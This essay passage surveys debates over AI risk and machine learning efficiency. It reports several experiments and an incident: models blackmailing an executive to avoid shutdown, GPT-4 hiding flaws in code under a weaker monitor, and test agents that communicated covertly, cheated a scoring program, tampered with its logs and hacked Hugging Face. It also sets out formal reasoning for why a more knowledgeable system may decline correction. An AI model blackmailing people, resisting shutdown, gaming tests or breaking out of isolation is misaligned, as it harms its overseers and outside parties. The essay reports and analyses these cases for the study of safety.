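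Some experiments suggest that models can treat a shutdown as an obstacle. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails. From these, a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a real office. But the experiment shows that a model can behave this way without anyone building in a desire for power.

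### When a machine has reason to accept correction

Step 3 has exceptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a machine whose only goal is to help a person but which is unsure what would help. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. If the machine acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first, and the person blocks the action whenever it would be harmful, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving the person in charge.

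People make mistakes, however. If the machine has a probability *p* of being right that the action is good, and the person judges wrongly in a share *e* of cases, the averages are

- acting at once: 10 × (2*p* − 1)
- asking first: 10 × (*p* − *e*)

Asking is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the person has to be wrong less often than the machine. The person's error rate must be below 40 per cent when the machine is 60 per cent sure, and below 5 per cent when it is 95 per cent sure.

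So learning does affect step 3 indirectly. The more a system knows compared with its overseer, the less reason it has to accept correction, even if its only goal is to help. A developer could avoid this by training the system to accept correction whether or not it agrees, but safety would then depend on that training rather than on the system's uncertainty.

### Capability is not yet power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the inference that more capable models are more likely to escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that greater capability need not bring it. A model might know how to run a power station but be unable to operate one unless somebody connects it. Companies can limit a system's permissions, monitor it and install emergency cut-offs, as they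 do with other hazardous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people owe much of their power to technology, and people will have AI tools too.

High intelligence is not the same as control, but companies have a strong reason to give AI systems power, because an agent that can send payments and change software is worth more than one that can only make suggestions. A system could also gain access through people. Hinton said in 2023 that AI systems that can't pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

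Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this reply and predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested AI against professional persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

AI had already been more persuasive than ordinary people and elite competitive debaters in the same series of studies. The researchers then recruited 19 canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In typed conversations, the canvassers changed people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI changed them by 5.9 points more. In a test with real donations, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points compared with a control group. AI raised it by about three times as much (95 per cent confidence interval 16.6 to 26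 points).

Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques for encouraging donations, which the researchers had listed in advance. Broad knowledge should help most with one of these techniques, explaining what a donation would achieve in practice, because a canvasser can't remember the relevant facts for every charity and every doubt a donor might raise.

The canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or faces, which presumably matter a lot on a doorstep. Many people are also glad to give to charity, and convincing an engineer to hand over a password is harder, especially if she has to ask a colleague to approve it. The study is strong evidence that professional persuaders are well below the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't refute the narrower prediction about people acting against their own interests.

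### Can people oversee something more capable?

Hinton often asks how many examples there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one, including in an interview in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. According to Fortune (2025), the only example he can think of is a baby controlling its mother.

People can restrain others who know more than they do. A patient can sue a surgeon, and a minister who knows no physics can close a nuclear reactor. But the differences in ability in these examples are much smaller than the ones Hinton has in mind. These restraints also depend on experts who disagree, as when a second surgeon testifies against the first. Copies of one model may all make the same mistake or pursue the same goal, so one copy may be a poor check on another.

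Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly work out which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Pinker, who was on the same panel as Hinton at Starmus, argued that trust should depend on being able to check how a person or machine reached its conclusion. Such checking works well for mathematical proofs and software with clear tests, but much less well for advice on how to run an economy, where the results may take years and have many causes.

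Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one in *AI Control*. GPT-4 wrote computer programs and sometimes tried to hide a deliberate flaw in them. The much weaker GPT-3.5 rated how suspicious each program looked, and people inspected a few of the most suspicious. The best arrangements caught most of the flaws while keeping most of the benefit of using GPT-4. So step 4 doesn't always hold, though a weaker checker is likely to miss more as the difference in ability grows.

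Fast learning during use creates a different problem for overseers, because safety tests measure a model's behaviour before release and the model may later learn something that changes it. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in about half the moves that people needed. If an agent can find a way around a rule in an afternoon and its overseers read its records once a week, they may not find out until days later.

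After a conversation ends, today's models keep such lessons only in saved notes, which helps overseers because they can read or delete the notes. But Astra's private shorthand suggests that the notes won't always be easy to read. A model that kept learning in its parameters would be much harder to reset.

Sharing makes a rare discovery much more dangerous. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a hole in a security system. For 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is

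1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

If the agents can't communicate, on average about one of them can use the hole. If they can communicate, there is a 70 per cent chance that all 1,200 can use it. Agents based on the same model may all try the same things, which would lower that chance, but one success would still be enough to let all of them use the hole.

Copying also helps overseers. A developer can correct one model and replace every copy within hours, or save a model and test it in the same situation thousands of times. No one can do either with a person. Whether sharing makes loss of control more likely therefore depends on whether overseers discover a problem before the copies exploit it.

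### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, the safety group where Greenblatt works. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, an account of METR's report by the Argentine university UNDEF, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

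Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. METR concluded in its report that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, whereas early news reports said they did it to steal the test's solutions.

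The incident is a small example of step 3. Access to another company's systems was a means to the score the agents were pursuing, and no urge to dominate was necessary. The incident also makes LeCun's reply about safeguards look weaker, because OpenAI's safeguards failed.

AI agents evidently don't need human-level sample efficiency to cause harm autonomously. The agents' underlying models had learned about computer security from far more text and practice than any human hacker gets. During the attack, the agents adapted quickly and shared what they found by posting on a message board. Copies of a model can share more by averaging their parameter changes, but posting messages was enough for these agents to do a lot of damage.

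A lasting takeover would probably require more efficient learning than hacking does. Inefficient learners can become good at computer security because there is plenty of material to train on and an attempt usually succeeds or fails at once. Keeping control of factories and power stations for years, while people tried to take them back, would involve many situations that no developer could have trained a model for. OpenAI also contained the agents once it had traced the attack to them, so people had not fully lost control.

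The evidence also has limits. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for only six days, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* criticised the company for setting very restrictive terms of access. The same discussion quotes one agent that decided not to take part because it judged another agent's uploads malicious, so a shared message board didn't make every agent behave the same way. But METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

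### Jensen Huang against Hinton's forecasts

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power most leading AI models. In a September 2026 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he said Hinton's estimate of the danger was not based on science or research. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also called such forecasts harmful because they might scare young people away from college, and called the forecasters' record "horrible".

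Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang's example was Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists. In 2016 Hinton said AI would clearly do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

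The mistake counts against Hinton's dates, including his estimate of three to ten years. It also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since software that reads scans well doesn't automatically take over the work of a hospital department. But Hinton spent decades working on neural networks while most of his field dismissed them, and he was right about what they could do.

Huang has also made a forecast, telling CBS News in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Hinton replied on CNN that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather'* (2026). That objection applies equally to both men's forecasts, and it makes a figure of exactly zero harder to defend than a wide range. Hinton has also pointed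 out that Huang wants to sell more chips. This is a reason to examine Huang's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Huang's practical argument is better than his attack on Hinton. He told Klein that the Hugging Face incident revealed two engineering problems: testers have to isolate agents properly, and developers have to specify which ways of reaching a goal are off limits. He said that a company that can't control its product shouldn't release it, and that if laboratories can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He also expects companies to put far more of their effort into testing.

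Hinton could agree with nearly all of this, but he and Huang disagree about whether the engineering will be ready in time. Holding back a product wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were unreleased. Klein also mentioned a letter in which more than 1,300 laboratory employees said that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. Huang replied that nobody is forcing companies to release untested products, which is true, but the employees were describing the disadvantage of waiting while rivals continue.

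### Where the 10 to 20 per cent comes from

Hinton usually puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, but the event and the time period vary. Scribner describes this figure as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton, at a conference session, gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years. On *Firing Line*, he agreed with other researchers who put the chance of AI destroying humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, 20 per cent over twenty years and 10 per cent over ten would both mean about 1 per cent a year.

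He didn't calculate the number from the learning comparison or anything else. He told CNN in August 2026 that such estimates amount to a "wild guess", and told the conference session that they are gut feelings. In 2024 he said his own estimate would be above 50 per cent, but that he gave 10 to 20 per cent to take account of people he knew who thought the risk was lower. He defends a much weaker claim most firmly. In an interview reported by Fortune, he said the chance of AI taking control is very likely more than 1 per cent and less than 99 per cent.

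Huang is therefore right that the estimate isn't a scientific measurement. Hinton answered, in an October 2026 Guardian interview summarised in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, that he uses the number to show that the risk is serious. Nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Even if his estimate were ten times too high, a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth would mean about 80 million deaths on average.

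That calculation isn't enough on its own, because anyone can invent a disaster and give it a 1 per cent chance. There must also be some evidence that the danger is real. Experiments like Lynch and colleagues' and incidents like the one at Hugging Face provide some, without settling whether machines learn better than brains.

Hinton compares the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which frightened the public but released little radiation. In a November 2026 interview with Channel 4 News, he said AI's Chernobyl was still to come and might bring people to their senses, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. He told The Guardian that such an event might happen by 2027, and that within a decade people will know whether they can manage AI's dangers. iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»*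 also reports him saying that AI could still bring a wonderful future, and that he isn't a doomer.

### Could AI care about people?

Hinton had no solution in 2023. He now thinks if people can't stay in charge of a more intelligent system, they should try to make it care about them. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI a "maternal instinct", so that a superintelligent system would treat people as a mother treats her baby. He told NDTV in September 2026 (*You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*) that companies should spend a lot of money on finding out whether they can create AIs that will "always like us more than they like themselves". On Channel 4 News he said developers should train AI to behave well instead of pursuing its goals regardless of the consequences.

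This remedy targets step 3 and would work even if the other steps were true. In the example with invented numbers, an improvement at step 3 also made the largest difference. But a system that cared about people might still overrule them, as a loving mother decides when her child goes to bed. People might have to give up control and rely on the system's goodwill, with no way to correct it if it misjudged what was good for them.

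LeCun, who thinks the danger is exaggerated, wants something similar. In August 2025 he responded that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, in which engineers build limits into a system so that it can pursue only the goals people give it. Two of the limits he suggested were empathy and submission to humans. The two men roughly agree on what a safe system would be like, but disagree about how hard it will be to build one.

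Nobody has yet shown how to build a maternal instinct into an AI model. Human mothers care for their babies partly because of hormones and brain circuits that evolved over millions of years, and some parents still harm their children. A developer can reward a model for acting kindly, but a model that has only learned what its testers like may give the same answers as one that cares about people.

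Hinton therefore also wants strict regulation, and he wants companies to slow their race until they have reliable safeguards. He thinks rival countries could cooperate because an AI takeover would be bad for all of them. He especially wants them to hold back before AI systems can design their own successors without human help. He doubts anyone would get a second chance if an attempt to build a caring AI failed after that point.

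## If brains still learn better, is the danger smaller?

People who reject Hinton's view that machines learn better than brains aren't always less worried than he is. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Steven Byrnes both think the brain has something that today's learning methods lack. Bouchard concludes that human-level AI is probably a long way off, while Byrnes thinks it could arrive suddenly and with almost no warning.

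### Two conclusions from the same gap

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can think, plan and learn as competently as a person. Bouchard lists six problems that researchers would have to solve first, including data efficiency, generalisation and continual learning, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. He considers AGI very unlikely within five to ten years and thinks nobody can tell whether it is 30 or 120 years away.

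Part of this is out of date. Bouchard wrote in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need, which seems to be progress on generalisation. The forecast is also more confident than the argument allows, because if nobody understands the problem well enough to say whether solving it will take 30 years or 120, it is hard to be sure that it won't take eight.

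In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes treats the brain as proof that a much better learning method exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, repeats roughly the same small circuit about 100 million times, and he thinks it starts life nearly blank and learns almost everything by one general method. That method has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it let people invent computers and rockets, which evolution can't have prepared them for. Byrnes believes language models lack this method and will never become superintelligent, however large they get.

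If the method is simple, it might need little further work once somebody has the main idea. Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, so a team of ten would need at most three years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years. His imagined system would also learn a new job by itself, as a person does, so nobody would have to adapt it to each industry. It could therefore become extremely powerful before any company had put it to use. Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes puts the chance of doom at 90 per cent.

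One objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes admits that people rarely overlook a very profitable idea for long, but it does happen. Suitcases and wheels both existed long before anyone sold suitcases with wheels. This shows that a simple idea can go unnoticed, but not that there is a simple learning method left to find. Byrnes relies on the brain as evidence that one exists, and neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is.

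Byrnes forecasts that AGI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, so a breakthrough in 15 years would fit both his view and Bouchard's. Byrnes has said that their positions sound compatible. They mainly disagree about whether there would be time to prepare after the breakthrough, which depends partly on how much computing power the new method would need.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses:

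- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second.
- Reproducing the effect of one signal might take a computer between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations. The total is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10²⁴ operations. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times as many, and that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, 500 times as many. So if engineers could run the brain's learning method on chips at Carlsmith's rate, they could give a system 32 years of experience with a five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

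In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that the brain needs even less, with 10¹⁴ operations per second as a conservative upper limit. He reasons that synapses probably carry fewer signals than Carlsmith allowed for and that one operation per signal should be enough. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is close to that limit.

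Byrnes would reduce the requirement by perhaps another factor of 100, because engineers could run the learning method directly instead of imitating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a single step, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. The principle is sound, but Byrnes acknowledges that he hasn't justified the factor of 100.

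The table shows how much the conclusion depends on these choices. The last column assumes that the card always runs at full speed.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations in a billion seconds | Compared with Grok 4 | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, with the extra factor of 100 | 10¹² | 10²¹ | 1/500,000 | 140 days |
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 1/5,000 | 38 years |
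| Carlsmith's middle figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1/500 | 380 years |
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 1/5 | 38,000 years |

Byrnes's guess that one gaming card could train a human-level system from scratch is plausible only if almost every uncertain number turns out low. At Carlsmith's middle figure, training in a year would take about 380 cards. That is too many to run at home, but a university could afford them. Renting data-centre chips instead would cost about $1.4 million, if each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour.

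The true requirement could be higher than any of these figures if, as Sutskever has suggested, neurons do more computing than the estimates assume. Memory is another difficulty. The card has 24 gigabytes, and storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 4,000 such cards. Byrnes answers that a person learns less than 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) in total. That limit is a hundred times Landauer's estimate of what people remember, so it leaves plenty of room for skills. But a network may need more connections to learn this much than to store it.

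A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objects that most of the brain's synapses are silent at any moment. Graphics cards get their speed from doing large blocks of similar multiplications at once, so a brain-like network might run at only a small fraction of a card's rated speed.

### Hardware overhang

If a learning method needs much less computing than today's methods, companies will already have the chips to run it, which researchers call a hardware overhang. A data centre with 100,000 of the rented chips described above does 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. It could do 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours if the work can be divided among the chips. Some of it probably can't be, because a learner has to try one thing before deciding what to try next. The data centre could instead run 40,000 learners at once, each at the speed of a human brain.

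Normally, a much more capable model requires a larger data centre, which takes years to build and is hard to hide. With a large overhang, governments might have only weeks between hearing of a discovery and facing its effects.

Some people conclude that researchers should find better methods soon, before the world builds more chips. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that to help. When he wrote in 2023, about 130,000 RTX 4090s had been sold, mostly, it seems, to people with gaming PCs. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, those cards could already run nearly 11,000 brains, so he would rather have the extra years for safety research. The case for hurrying is stronger if a brain needs 10¹⁷, because the same cards could then run only about 100.

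The overhang also weakens rules that identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A run of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of that threshold, would not trigger the presumption. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could eventually train such a system, so inspecting the largest data centres would help only slightly.

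He also thinks campaigns against language models may encourage the research he fears most, because scientists looking for an alternative can present their work as safer. He says many already describe it with words such as "robustness" and "controllability".

### Is the brain already near its physical limits?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and graphics chips, doubts that a new method could produce such a sudden leap. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022) he argued that the brain is already close to the best that physics allows for a computer of its kind.

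The minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain that runs on 20 watts and does 10¹⁵ operations per second uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, nearly 7 million times that minimum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, has pointed to a gap of roughly this size as evidence that machines could greatly improve on the brain.

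Cannell replies that this is the wrong minimum. A synapse does something like a multiplication, which involves many bits. Each step also needs extra energy to keep random heat from spoiling the result, and the brain uses much of its energy to carry signals from place to place. After allowing for this, he finds little room for improvement. He expects human-level AI to need about as much training computation as GPT-4 and superintelligence to need far more. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he calls a very fast takeoff "possible but unlikely".

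Even if Cannell is right about energy, an energy-efficient computer can still run a wasteful method. The brain didn't evolve to do science, and brains can be very inefficient at tasks they didn't evolve for. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any person. In Byrnes's rough comparison, a superhuman chess network can have fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Nobody knows whether science is more like chess in this respect or needs most of what a human brain does.

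A machine can also use much more than 20 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as 5 million brains. If its chips were 100 times less efficient than neurons, it could still do the work of 50,000 brains. Cannell's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will advance suddenly on existing chips than to doubt that it will surpass people. It also doesn't refute the estimate of 10²⁴ operations, which is within Cannell's own range of 10²³ to 10²⁵ for thirty years of brain activity.

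### Does learning from less data take more computing?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* challenges both Byrnes and Bouchard. It argues that known techniques can close most of the data gap without a breakthrough, but that most of them use extra computation to learn more from each example. EfficientZero, for instance, tried about 15,000 imagined moves for every real one.

The same tradeoff appears with text. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), Zitong Yang and colleagues looked for pairs of related documents in a model's training data. They trained a second model to generate one document in each pair from the other, then used it to generate new documents for training the first model. The new documents produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have produced. The method required extra computation for finding the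 pairs, training the second model and generating the new documents.

The essay concludes that training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times more computing than the best consumer card can provide. If so, governments could still learn a lot by monitoring large data centres. The finished model might run on a single card, but it probably couldn't improve itself much there.

Byrnes answers that his low estimate comes mainly from how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only partly from how little data it needs. The survey covers only known techniques, so it can't rule out an unknown one, and its author admits to possibly lacking imagination about the alternatives. It is better evidence about the next few years than about what is eventually possible.

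The two positions are closer than they look. Carlsmith's middle figure implies 380 graphics cards running for a year, which is much nearer to the author's 1,000 than to Byrnes's single card. Even a requirement of several hundred cards would make the technology hard to control, since many more organisations own that many than own a giant data centre.

### What slow learning gives to safety now

Because models need so much data, developers can limit what a model learns by leaving material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a small classifier to check them, which added less than 1 per cent to the computation for training. The resulting models did as well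 on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The protection withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, which was over ten times better than earlier safeguards added after pretraining. That is about 900 textbooks of 500 pages each, at roughly 330,000 tokens per book. A biology student could learn the material from far fewer, and the safeguard works partly because the model needs so much more text than she does.

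Filtering did not stop the models from using the missing facts when the researchers put them in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right documents, or a model that can search the web, may therefore get around the filter without any further training.

Filters also miss some harmful material. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that its best filter reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25, so the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Imperfect filters are more useful against learners that need many examples. Suppose 10,000 documents explain a dangerous technique and a filter removes all but ten. Today's models would probably learn very little from ten documents among trillions of tokens, but a person might learn the technique from one.

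Fixed parameters give developers another advantage. A company can spend weeks testing a model and then release exactly the same parameters.

### What a fast learner would undo

Sutskever's superintelligent 15-year-old would have neither of these safeguards. He told Patel that a company might release it and let it learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job, partly by trial and error. Testing it before release would be like interviewing a school leaver. An employer can find out whether she is bright and seems honest, but not what she will know or want after ten years at work.

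Patel added that the copies could pool what they learned in different jobs. He thinks the combined model would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own software. If a million copies each worked for one day, together they would gain over 4,000 years of experience, counting 240 working days in a year. During a three-week safety test, they would gain more than 60,000 years. Much of that experience would be repetitive, and diminishing returns would make it worth far less than 60,000 years of one person's learning. But by the time the results arrived, the system would still have changed in ways the testers couldn't predict.

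Filtering would also become much harder. A copy working in a hospital laboratory needs information about dangerous microbes, and if all copies share what they learn, the copy that helps a stranger with his homework will have that information too. The developer could keep sensitive jobs separate, but would lose some of the benefit of sharing.

Sutskever still wants companies to release powerful AI gradually. He says he now gives this more weight because people, including most AI researchers, find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet. Patel makes the related argument that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. This is a good reason to prefer gradual release, but it works only if the early failures are small and the system changes slowly enough for the fixes to stay useful. If Byrnes is right, there might be no period in which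 people could find and fix failures this way.

### Could a slow learner discover the better method?

In his June 2026 essay, Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He leaves the question of whether that can work for a later essay.

Bouchard says AGI cannot invent itself, because people must first build an AI that can invent things. They do have to build one first, but it could invent things without being generally intelligent or learning efficiently. Byrnes expects language models to help with the search for the method, much as software libraries and Google have. He says it would make little difference to him if they found it alone, because he worries most about what happens afterwards.

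There is some evidence that automated research can improve learning methods. For example, the AI system Qiushi Engine produced the leading BabyLM entry, although its lead was small and the entry used a familiar kind of network.

Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). They used a computer to search for a rule that game-playing programs could use to learn from experience. Many programs played 57 Atari games while the computer kept adjusting the rule to help them learn better. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on those games and on a separate collection of games not used in the search.

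This result supports Forethought's argument that a learning method can work well far beyond the tasks used to develop it, even though a trained network often can't. For example, a network trained only on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can train a network to play either game. So a method that automated researchers developed entirely on computer tasks might also work in an office or a factory. Companies could then gather the necessary experience quickly. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their work for four months, the system would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

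Forethought also identifies a handicap it calls a paradigm tax. Today's models understand current AI methods because people have written millions of articles and programs about them. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists. The AI could write its own tutorials and examples, but that takes time and computation, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. An AI that had matched human researchers might therefore fall behind them again as soon as it made a major discovery.

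Forethought expects the tax to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, as long as the tax stays about the same at each step. Suppose three successive breakthroughs would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the tax makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. But the tax may grow if later methods have even less in common with anything people have written about. If it makes the first breakthrough take 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each takes 18 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Nobody has measured which pattern is more realistic.

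Even AI models that learn inefficiently are fairly well suited to research on sample efficiency, because a computer can run and score the experiments automatically. The main difficulty is that an idea that works in a small network may fail in a large one, and large experiments are expensive. Slow learning therefore seems more likely to delay the discovery of a more efficient learning method than to prevent it.

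### Companies looking for a brain-like method

Human researchers may find a learning method as good as the brain's before AI does. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes Flapping Airplanes, a company that has raised $180 million to build AI that learns more as people do. Its founders estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, and they are willing to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step correction of parameters that backpropagation makes possible. If Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power is right, the $180 million would pay for over 100 training runs, each using as much computation as a brain does in a human lifetime.

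Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation with the more modest aim of building models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. He was seeking between $500 million and $1 billion in funding. A hundredfold saving would reduce 10 trillion tokens to 100 billion, which is still 500 times what a person gets. Tworek says he left OpenAI because this kind of basic research was no longer a priority there.

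Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, argues that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used at most 64 chips each, and he reckons about two of today's chips could do the same work. But the transformer became important only after others had tried it on a larger scale, as Patel pointed out, so a small experiment may not be enough to recognise the right idea.

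Sutskever told Patel that human learning proves a better method is possible. He said he has opinions about how it works but can't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't tell how close his company is to developing it.
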